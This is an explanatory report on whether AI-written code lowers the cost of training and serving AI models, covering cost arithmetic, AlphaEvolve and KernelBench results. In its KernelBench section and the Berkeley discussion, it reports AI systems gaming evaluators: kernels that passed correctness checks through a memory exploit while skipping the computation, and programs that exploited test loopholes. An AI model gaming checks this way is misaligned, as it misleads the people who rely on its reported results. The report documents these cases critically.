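# Can AI-written code meaningfully cut the cost of training and running AI?

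## What determines the cost of training and running an AI model

A large language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers pay for computation at two stages, training and inference. During training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, split into short pieces called tokens, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Training a leading model takes months on many thousands of chips. During inference, also called serving, the model answers users one token at a time and its parameters stay fixed. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), chiefly from Nvidia, though Google runs much of its own work on a chip it designed, the TPU.

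AI models now write some of the software that runs on these chips. The savings depend on which software improves and how much of the bill is for work that uses it.

### Kernels, compilers and schedulers

A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, with a little fast memory nearby and a much larger, slower memory further away. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. The programmer decides how to divide the data into blocks, which units handle each block, and when each block moves between the two memories. Two kernels can give the same answer but differ several-fold in speed, often because one leaves the arithmetic units idle while data is moving. A common remedy is fusion, which combines several kernels into one. Three separate kernels would each fetch the same numbers from slow memory and write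 them back, while a fused kernel fetches them once, does all three steps and writes once.

Few AI researchers write kernels themselves. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and a compiler translates that description into instructions for a particular chip, fusing and rearranging operations. Good compilers matter a great deal. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, an account of Google's TPU fleet, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) credit the company's XLA compiler with a sevenfold gain over earlier records on one standard test. They also warn that an optimisation that helps one workload may slow another.

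The cluster scheduler sits above all this and assigns jobs to chips. A training job cannot start until all the chips requested for it are free and suitably arranged on the network. Bad placement raises costs by slowing the job down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the slowdown from random placement on a 512-GPU cluster at two to three times, due to network congestion.

### The cost identity

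One equation ties these layers to the bill:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations needed} \times \text{price of chip time}}{\text{peak operations per unit of chip time} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

The operations are additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, or FLOPs, and their number can be estimated closely from the size of the model. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, uses these figures for inference and training, plus a term for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention makes up about 22% of the operations in the eight-billion-parameter model of *Format-Aware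 Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports roughly 2% for its own training run. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those are counted.

The price of chip time is the hourly cost of one chip, either in rent or in the owner's spending on hardware, power and buildings. In October 2026, Nvidia's H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, as reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Peak operations are the most arithmetic the chip could do in that hour if none of its arithmetic units were ever idle. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful model computation.

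Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, excluding attention. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 4.2 million chip-hours and costs about $11.4 million at the transaction price. At 20%, it would cost twice as much. Serving the model takes a third as many operations per token as training, so inference will have used more operations than training once it has served more than 30 trillion tokens.

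Code can lower the cost of training and running a model by raising utilisation, reducing the operations needed, or speeding up the research that discovers such reductions. Work on utilisation is systems engineering, which makes the same computation run faster or on fewer chips. A reduction in the operations needed to reach a given level of capability is a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

### Utilisation and its ceiling

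Engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token requires, then dividing by the chip's peak operations per second. The result is usually called model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. It excludes extra arithmetic, such as recomputing intermediate results that a program discarded to save memory.

Published values differ widely. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) cites 40% to 70% for training frontier models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises aiming above 40%. But *Beam Model Technical Report* gives lower figures for an actual run on Nvidia's newer B300 chips: 21% in steady operation, even after optimisation, and 18% including the warm-up after restarts. The 40% to 70% range summarises other papers, so it is risky to assume that every large run achieves it.

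Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so the largest possible gain is one divided by the present utilisation. That is 2.5 times at 40%, nearly five times at 21%, and about 1.4 times at 70%. In practice engineers will fall well short of this limit, because some of the waiting comes with the size of the job. A model too large for one chip has to be split across many, and the chips must then exchange results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates the overhead of one common way of splitting at 10–15% on 64 GPUs. Another method passes work through a chain of chips like an assembly line. With four stages, the chips are idle for about 15–25% of the time while the line fills and drains.

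To measure the efficiency of a whole fleet of chips, Wongpanich and colleagues multiply three fractions: the share of the fleet's time that goes to jobs with all the chips they need, the share of that time that produces progress saved in a checkpoint, and the program's speed as a share of its ideal speed. In Google's fleet, the first fraction was already above 95% for jobs of every size, so even a perfect scheduler could have added only about 5% to output by this measure.

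The ceiling also depends on what counts as the peak. Chips perform more operations per second when the numbers have fewer digits, so moving a run from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic raises the peak of the same hardware. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* still divides its 4-bit throughput by the 16-bit peak, so its result measures effective speed rather than how fully the 4-bit circuits are used, and could in principle exceed 100%. The move to 4-bit arithmetic belongs in the peak term of the identity, and it helps only if the model learns equally well from coarser numbers.

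The identity fits serving less well. To produce a token, the chip must read every active parameter from memory, and it does little arithmetic with each one unless it handles many requests together. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that in such memory-bound work, a GPU can register as busy while its MFU drops. Better arithmetic code then helps little, because memory speed limits throughput to less than the identity suggests. Jason Li's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6 times over a year in which raw 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6 times. His index also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

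### Amdahl's law

A faster kernel helps only during the time the chip spends in that kernel. Amdahl's law expresses this for an operation that takes a share *s* of the running time and becomes *k* times as fast:

$$\text{share of running time saved} = s\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

If an operation takes 20% of the running time, making it twice as fast cuts the total by 10%, and no speedup of that operation can cut it by more than 20%. If the price of chip time is fixed, the cost falls by the same percentage. Savings from speeding up several operations add together.

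A kernel's speedup alone is therefore not enough to work out how much running time a workload will save. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, consider a kernel that runs 1.235 times as fast as the one it is compared with. If the operation it speeds up takes 3% of the running time, the kernel saves about 0.6% of the total. If the operation takes 40%, the formula gives a saving of 7.6% (the paper prints 9%, apparently from multiplying 40% by the 23.5% speedup). Estimating the possible saving for a whole workload also requires its addressable share, the fraction of running time spent in operations that new kernels could plausibly speed up. This share ranged from 8.9% to 58.2% in the seven workloads profiled in the paper.

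### Fewer operations, and faster research

Utilisation does not affect the numerator of the fraction, the number of operations needed for training. A better model design or cleaner data can reduce that number, because the developer then reaches the same capability with less computation. Such improvements are usually measured by their compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines this gain as *C′/C*, where *C* is the compute used to train a model to which the new method is applied, and *C′* is the estimated compute an ordinary model would need to perform equally well without the method. If the ordinary model would need five times the compute, the gain is 5. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) expresses the gain as a saving, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given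 result has a gain of 2 and halves the number of training operations in the cost identity.

The gain can depend on the size of the training run, so a gain measured on a small test model may be larger or smaller in a full-scale run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore writes it as a function *f(C)*, where the new method needs *C/f(C)* of training compute to match what the old one achieves with *C*. The gain also measures only training compute, and a method may raise other costs. Davidson and colleagues credit chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason step by step before it answers, with a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, but each answer then costs about ten times as much to produce. They also caution that a gain on one benchmark need not carry over to others, whereas extra training compute tends to improve performance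 broadly.

Nobody knows the smallest amount of computation that a given capability requires, so these reductions have no known limit comparable to 100% utilisation. They are still not easy to find. Tadepalli (2026) observes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that each idea can be found only once. AI developers have already found some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

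Code also affects how quickly researchers find the next cost reduction. Researchers think of ideas, write programs to test them, and run the tests on chips set aside for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says that ideas and chips limit each other, since researchers need chips to learn which ideas work and need ideas to make good use of the chips. AI-written code can ease both limits by getting experiments ready sooner and fitting more of them onto the same chips. Here too, the eventual saving has no fixed ceiling, because researchers who search faster can keep finding new methods. But Amdahl's law still limits how much faster any one project can go. If programming takes a third of a project's time, and waiting for runs and interpreting them takes the rest, instant programming shortens the project by a third.

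### Unit cost and total spending

The costs discussed here are unit costs, meaning the cost of one training run to a given standard or one answer of a given quality. Total spending is the unit cost multiplied by the number of runs or answers people buy, so it can rise steeply even when the unit cost falls sharply.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of running the newest models on those benchmarks rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year, as the models grew and generated longer chains of reasoning. The paper attributes a factor of about three a year in the price decline to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better data and new model designs, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stiffer competition. These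 estimates are based on the cheapest models at each level of performance, and the decline is markedly slower when every model is included. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses list prices and finds that the price of inference at constant quality fell by 70% a year (a factor of 3.3). The average price that buyers paid fell by only 17% a year, which implies that they used most of the gain to buy better models.

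Developers' spending has risen. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, another Epoch AI analysis. This fourfold annual growth doesn't show that efficiency work has failed, because cheaper computation makes more uses worthwhile. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, which William Stanley Jevons described for coal in the nineteenth century.

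Falling prices are also weak evidence of falling costs, because a seller can lower its price by cutting its margin as well as by finding a better kernel. During 2026, GPU rents rose while token prices plunged. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the drop in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers used far more AI that year, but growth in their spending slowed sharply.

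### What counts as AI-written code

AI-written code is code generated by an AI model. The model may have answered a single request, worked as an agent inside a company's codebase, or produced thousands of variants for an evaluator, an automatic test that checks whether each one is correct and how fast it runs. People usually still choose the goal and approve the result. The definition excludes ordinary compilers, even though they generate code automatically, and autotuners, which try out preset block sizes for a kernel a human wrote. If an engineer rewrites half of what the model proposed, the result is a borderline case.

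The amount of code AI writes does not measure how much money that code saves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research and development AI performs. A company could report a very high figure with no change in what it spends on chips, if the AI-written code runs little on the expensive chips or is no more efficient than what its engineers would have written.

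The fair comparison is therefore with what human engineers would have found anyway. The best software already available is part of that baseline. Agarwal and colleagues time each AI-written kernel against the fastest of several alternatives. In one of their measurements, on a table-lookup operation common in recommendation systems, PyTorch took 0.182 milliseconds in its default mode and 0.044 milliseconds with its compiler switched on. An AI-written kernel twice as fast as the default would look like a success, but it would be only about half as fast as the compiled version, which is free to any user.

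The rest of the baseline lies in the future, so nobody can observe it. If a company spends $40 billion a year on compute, about Anthropic's current rate, an AI-written change that cuts the whole bill by 1% is worth $400 million a year until someone else would have thought of it. If the company's engineers would have made the same change six months later, the AI's contribution is $200 million, minus the cost of the search, plus the value of whatever those engineers did with the time they saved.

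## AlphaEvolve: scheduling and training code at Google

Google has reported two savings of about 1% from AI-written code, one across its data centres and one in the training of its Gemini models. Both came from AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve has language models rewrite a program thousands of times and builds on the versions that score best. It is a good first case because Google put the code into production and published its effect on the whole system as well as on the part that changed.

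### How the search works

An engineer supplies a working program, called the seed, and an evaluator that scores any modified version of it. The seed can be crude, but it has to run. The engineer also marks which blocks of code AlphaEvolve may change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the technical paper on the system, describe a loop that then runs without human help:

1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
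2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the engineer has provided.
3. A Gemini model proposes an edit by quoting the lines to remove and writing the lines to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the loop starts again.

The original version used two models. The faster one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote most of the proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones.

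The database keeps weaker programs that work differently as well as the best ones, because a search that always continued from the best program so far would soon be making tiny changes to a single design. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two standard techniques for this. One divides the population into "islands" that evolve largely separately. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by traits such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each kind. Keeping a population seems to help. When Novikov and colleagues made every proposal start from the original seed, the search did worse on both mathematical problems they tried, but they didn't repeat the experiment on Google's infrastructure.

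### Why the score must be fast and reliable

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals, so each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can use about 100 compute-hours per test. A thousand such tests would take 100,000 compute-hours, which would cost $274,000 if each compute-hour were an hour on an H100 at the transaction price given earlier. Slow tests also delay the search, because later proposals build on earlier scores. AlphaEvolve can start with tests that need little compute and run the larger ones only on programs that pass.

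*Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (2026) describes a similar search for better prefetchers, the parts of a processor that fetch data before a program requests it. A full test takes even longer here, more than a day, so the search uses three tiers of tests. The researchers also had to replace a rule that treated any change below 1% as noise, because it would have discarded real gains. Noise is a good reason to score a kernel by itself, since a 23% kernel speedup is easy to detect but the 1% it takes off a training run might not be.

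The score must also be hard to cheat. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for example by producing fast code that is wrong in ways the tests miss. Google largely avoided this problem in its two main production cases by choosing tasks where a bad proposal could waste resources but not give a wrong answer.

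### The scheduling heuristic

Borg, the software that manages Google's data centres, assigns each incoming job to a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. Some machines run out of one before the other. A machine with 100 gigabytes of free memory but no free processors can't accept another job, so the memory goes unused. Engineers call such leftovers stranded resources.

Borg uses a heuristic, a quick rule of thumb, to rank the machines that could take a job. AlphaEvolve started from the heuristic then in production and found a replacement that fits on a few lines. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. Then

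$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the machine with the highest score comes first. The two ratios add up to the least when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up processors and memory in the same proportion.

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, so the job would take half of each, for a score of −3. Machine B has 8 cores and 128 gigabytes free, so the job would take half the cores but only an eighth of the memory, for a score of about −4.9. The formula ranks A higher, and A then has room for exactly one more job of the same kind. On B, the job would leave 4 cores and 112 gigabytes free, and much of that memory would probably end up stranded.

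Novikov and colleagues scored the candidate heuristics in a simulator that used historical snapshots of Google's workloads, then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not seen. Google installed it across the fleet, where measurements confirmed the simulation results. The heuristic recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. It had been running for over a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the choice. The heuristic, a short formula, performed better, and engineers can read and debug it.

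This is strong evidence of a real saving, though perhaps not of a 0.7% saving on AI. Google's fleet runs far more than AI, and the formula uses only processors and memory. The paper doesn't report how much of the recovered capacity is on machines with AI chips. Better scheduling could probably recover less capacity on those machines, since Wongpanich and colleagues found that over 95% of time in Google's TPU fleet already went to jobs with all the chips they needed.

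### The training kernel, and Amdahl's law backwards

The second saving is in training itself. A chip multiplies large matrices in blocks called tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and details of the chip. Engineers can have an autotuner try many sizes, but they must rerun it whenever the shapes change. They can instead write a rule that picks a size for any shape, but this takes deep knowledge of the hardware.

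AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for one matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, timing each candidate on real TPUs. Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, then used half of them in the search and the other half for the final test. The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written. Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%.

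Amdahl's law gives the saving when the kernel's share of the running time is known. Here Google published the saving, so the same formula gives the share:

$$s = \frac{\text{share of time saved}}{1 - 1/k} = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 0.053$$

The kernel took about 5% of training time, calculated from its 23% speedup and the 1% saving in total training time. If "23% speedup" means 23% less running time, the share is 4.3%. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because the true saving could be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%, which puts the share between about 2% and 8%. The calculation also assumes that the 23% average reflects the mix of matrix shapes in a training run, and that the kernel does not run at the same time as other work, such as network transfers.

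The kernel's share of training time, about 5%, is surprisingly small, since matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model. Presumably other kernels or compiler-generated code do the rest of the multiplication. No improvement to this kernel could have saved much more than 5% of training time. Google's 1% saving would be worth $114,000 on the hypothetical $11.4 million training run described earlier, and every later run that uses the kernel would benefit too.

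The engineering time saved may matter as much. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise the kernel from several months to days, though according to the announcement the work previously took weeks. If engineers could have found the same rule in a few months, AlphaEvolve only brought the improvement forward by a few months. But the experts' rule was the one in use when the search began, so the improvement might have taken much longer without AlphaEvolve.

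### The attention kernel and the chip design

Google's largest reported speedup from AlphaEvolve is for a single kernel, and Google reported no corresponding figure for a whole workload. AlphaEvolve rewrote FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention mechanism, for one configuration of a model that Google serves on GPUs. It worked on intermediate code that the XLA compiler had already optimised, which engineers rarely edit. The kernel became 32% faster (the announcement gives "up to" 32.5%), and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. Because the changes could have introduced errors, the evaluator compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

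Neither account states whether Google uses this kernel in its service, or what share of serving time attention takes. A 32% speedup would save nearly 5% of total serving time if that share were 20%, several times the percentage saved in Gemini training, but only 0.7% if the share were 3%.

The hardware result is weaker. AlphaEvolve edited code in Verilog, a language for describing chips, to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit. TPU designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming chip. However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software that turns Verilog into circuits found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve. Google has not published how much area or power the change saved.

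### Google's later reports and outside users

Google has since reported more uses of AlphaEvolve, but no further cut in Gemini's training time. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, repeated the 0.7% and 1% figures in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May 2026, describes the system as a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs. It also credits AlphaEvolve with:

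- better rules for what to discard from a full cache, found in two days where people had previously needed months
- a 20% cut in how much data Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request
- compiler strategies that shrink the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%

All of this may lower Google's costs, but the update does not show how much any of it affects the total bill. AlphaEvolve is no longer the company's only such tool. In November 2026, Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* presented teams of agents that work with human experts on systems software and machine-learning engineering, among other fields.

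Outside companies report much bigger gains. When Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) published testimonials in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The payments company Klarna doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines and improved the model's quality, after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 candidate programs. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, made training and inference about four times as fast for models that predict the forces between atoms. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to write GPU kernels for its Frontier supercomputer, but its testimonial doesn't include a speedup figure.

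Doubling throughput halves the chip time per run, so Klarna's percentage reduction is much larger than Google's. Different starting points probably explain much of the gap. Google's kernel specialists had already worked on the code that AlphaEvolve improved, and few companies have such specialists. Klarna's engineers also credit "deep architectural rewrites", so the search may have changed the model as well as its training speed, in which case part of the gain would be algorithmic efficiency. The figures come from Google or its customers, and InfoQ notes that the July announcement included no independent benchmarks.

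### The same method outside Google

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have tried this kind of search with published baselines and small budgets. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, applied it to 11 problems in computer systems, mostly with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Each search took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost at most $20, not counting the hours or days that researchers spent setting it up. Seven of the problems bear directly on the cost of cloud computing or of running AI models:

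| Problem | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Placing models on GPUs | Published method | 18.5% cheaper |
| Running jobs with deadlines on cheap, interruptible cloud machines | Best published policy | 7% higher savings on average |
| The same problem across several cloud regions | The researchers' own adaptation of that policy | 26% cheaper |
| Reordering a table so that a language model can reuse earlier computation | Published method | Similar reuse; reordering at least 3 times as fast |
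| Balancing load between GPUs | Unpublished code from a leading AI lab | Same balance; computed 2 to 5 times as fast |
| Moving data between clouds | Published method | Same cost |
| Compressing a model's parameters | Researchers' work in progress | Similar size; 14.2% worse at predicting text |

The load-balancing result is the paper's most striking, but it also shows that a large speedup can save little time overall. Some models contain "experts", groups of parameters, and use only a few of these groups for each token. If many tokens need the same expert, the GPU that holds it falls behind the others, so a balancing program decides where to put copies of the busy experts. DeepSeek's open-source version took 540 milliseconds to run, the lab's unpublished version 19.6, and the evolved one 3.7. That is a fivefold speedup over the lab's code, though the paper's overview of results lists it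 as twofold. But the experts ended up no better balanced, so the model itself ran no faster. Even if a service rebalanced once a minute and every GPU stood idle while it did, the 16 milliseconds saved each time would be less than 0.03% of the service's running time.

Cheng and colleagues got most of their results in simulators, and the load-balancing simulator is only 168 lines long. Google's scheduling result is better evidence in this respect because Google confirmed it on its fleet. The Berkeley paper reports failures more openly, though, including searches that got stuck, solutions that worked only on the test data, and programs that exploited loopholes in the evaluator. When the task was to schedule database transactions as they arrived, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best known algorithm, which the researchers think the model had probably seen in training. It found a new algorithm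 when it could plan a whole batch in advance, and that algorithm's schedules finished in 34% less time than the known one's.

They also surveyed 31 doctoral students in the field about how they divide their time. Designing and evaluating algorithms, the two stages this kind of search automates, took about 42% of that time, so even an instant search would leave people with more than half of the work.

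### Do the gains accumulate?

Google's scheduling heuristic saves the same 0.7% every year, so AlphaEvolve has to find other improvements to lower costs further. Ten independent savings of 1% would cut the bill by just under 10%, and halving it would take 69. Even if AlphaEvolve made every part of a training run 23% faster, the run would still take 81% as long as before.

Later searches on the Berkeley problems suggest that some kinds of code run out of improvements quickly. *AgentDiscover* (2026) compares five search systems, including OpenEvolve and its own newer one. All five reach the same score on the model-placement task, and the newest system's solution for moving data between clouds is only 1.5% cheaper than OpenEvolve's. The gains are larger in load balancing and transaction scheduling, where its scores are 20% and 23% higher. TPU kernels also had room for improvement. *MaxKernel*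 (2026), which describes a separate system of agents, reports an average speedup of 1.62 times over XLA's optimised code on a set of benchmark kernels.

New chips and new models also create new opportunities to speed up code. A tiling rule that suits one TPU may suit the next one badly, and new model designs bring new matrix shapes. Engineers then have to tune the code again, and a search that takes days is worth running each time. Much of that work only restores efficiency lost in the change of hardware or model, so adding up the successive speedups would overstate how far costs have fallen. The lasting benefit is a shorter period of running badly tuned code on new hardware.

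Savings could compound if faster training led to better models, which then found larger savings. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a follow-up to the Berkeley paper, predicts such a "virtuous cycle" once researchers use these search systems to improve the systems themselves. AlphaEvolve fits this pattern, since it runs on Gemini and has made Gemini cheaper to train. But Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say each cycle takes months. A 1% saving shortens a three-month training run by less than a day.

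## KernelBench and speedups that turned out to be false

Google could time AlphaEvolve's kernel in Gemini's own training, but most other evidence on AI-written kernels comes from KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks released in December 2024. The best models now solve most of these tasks correctly. However, several of the largest reported speedups came from kernels that skipped the computation, and many smaller ones came from comparisons with needlessly slow PyTorch code.

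### How the benchmark works

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, sort the tasks into three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.
- Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good kernel can fuse.
- Level 3 has 50 complete networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

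Each task consists of a short PyTorch program, called the reference, and a function that generates random inputs of a fixed size. The model rewrites the program, replacing some or all of the PyTorch operations with kernels it wrote. It usually writes them in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for GPUs, or in Triton, a simpler alternative. The evaluator runs both programs on five random inputs and accepts the new one if the outputs agree within a set tolerance. It then times both, and the speedup is the reference's time divided by the new program's time.

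The score combines correctness with speed:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{kernel } i \text{ is correct and its speedup exceeds } p\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks, and 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So fast₀ is the share of tasks with a correct kernel, however slow, and fast₁ is the share with a correct kernel that runs faster than PyTorch.

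### Results from 2025 to 2026

With a single attempt per task, the first models tested usually failed to beat PyTorch's default mode. DeepSeek R1's kernels were faster on 12% of level 1 tasks, 36% of level 2 and 2% of level 3, and GPT-4o's were faster on 4%, 5% and 0%. Ouyang and colleagues then let models revise their kernels after seeing error messages and timings, and the best scores on the three levels rose to 43%, 72% and 18%.

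More attempts per task increased the speedups further. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, describes an agent that made up to 300 attempts at each task. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it reached an average speedup of 1.81 times, counting any task where it failed to beat the reference code as 1. METR calculated that the search would pay for itself once the optimised program had about 27 hours of work to do on an H100. That is cheap, but the reference code was plain PyTorch, and an AI company would already have tuned the code it uses heavily.

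By September 2026, GPT-5.6 was writing correct kernels for 91.1% of the level 1 problems that Agarwal and colleagues counted. After independent checks, only 22 of the 56 kernels were faster than the best PyTorch alternative. The median speedup among those 22 was 1.235 times, far below some of the figures published in the meantime.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that had language models write batches of kernels, timed them, and showed the models the best ones before the next batch. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250, but some tasks had speedups of 50 times or more. The company also released a dataset of more than 17,000 "verified" kernels.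 Its announcement emphasised the largest speedups, of 10 to 100 times on common operations, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

Sakana had published the kernels, so outsiders could run them, and one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle error in Sakana's code. He also pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which should have made the company suspicious. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a reposted news article, describes both findings.

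Sakana then confirmed that its system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluator, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. METR had described an exploit of this kind six days before Sakana's announcement. The evaluator first runs the PyTorch reference, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. The new kernel then requests memory for its output. If it gets the same region, the correct answer is already there, so a kernel that does nothing passes the check in almost no time. Sakana's exploit was probably similar, because Halfacree writes that the company had thrown out some early results in which kernels reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

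The company apologised, tightened its evaluator and promised a revised paper. Individual false results had shown speedups of 50 to 120 times, but the company's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the true gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), came out in September 2025. The researchers ran a newer version of the system on the 200 tasks of levels 1 and 2. The average speedup was 3.13 times across all the tasks and 1.49 times when tasks with known loopholes were excluded.

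They also built a stricter benchmark. On it, the best kernels for the forward pass, which computes a model's output, ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's default mode. Gains were smaller in the backward pass, which accounts for about two-thirds of the arithmetic in training.

Some of the huge speedups may have been real but unimportant. Sakana's original announcement listed a speedup of about 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one diagonal line. A kernel that skips the zeros can be many times faster than a general matrix multiplication, which processes them all, but an engineer could also skip them with one line of PyTorch.

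### Slow references

*Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, 2025) came out in May 2025 from the Stanford group behind KernelBench. It presented five kernels that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in a search over ten level 1 problems. Matrix multiplication ran at 1.01 times PyTorch's speed, softmax at 1.12, a convolution at 1.80, and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, at 4.84. A fused kernel for part of AlexNet was 2.9 times as fast as default PyTorch and 1.89 times as fast as compiled PyTorch.

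The comparison overstates these kernels' advantage because the PyTorch reference used 32-bit numbers, while the tolerance of 0.01 was loose enough for the AI's kernel to use 16-bit ones. Using 16-bit numbers halves memory traffic, and the GPU can process them on its tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once and are much faster than the ordinary arithmetic units. In the search for the convolution kernel, the switch to 16-bit tensor cores cut the running time from 7.54 to 3.46 milliseconds. Large models already train in 16 bits or fewer, so their developers have had this gain for years.

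The fixed input sizes also help, because a programmer who knows the exact dimensions can choose block sizes to suit them and leave out code for other cases, whereas PyTorch's kernels have to handle any size. Lange and colleagues tested some of Sakana's later kernels on new sizes. The layer normalisation kernels lost part of their advantage, but the kernels for a block of an image network kept theirs. Specialising is legitimate in a training run, where the dimensions rarely change, but less useful in a service that receives requests of varying lengths.

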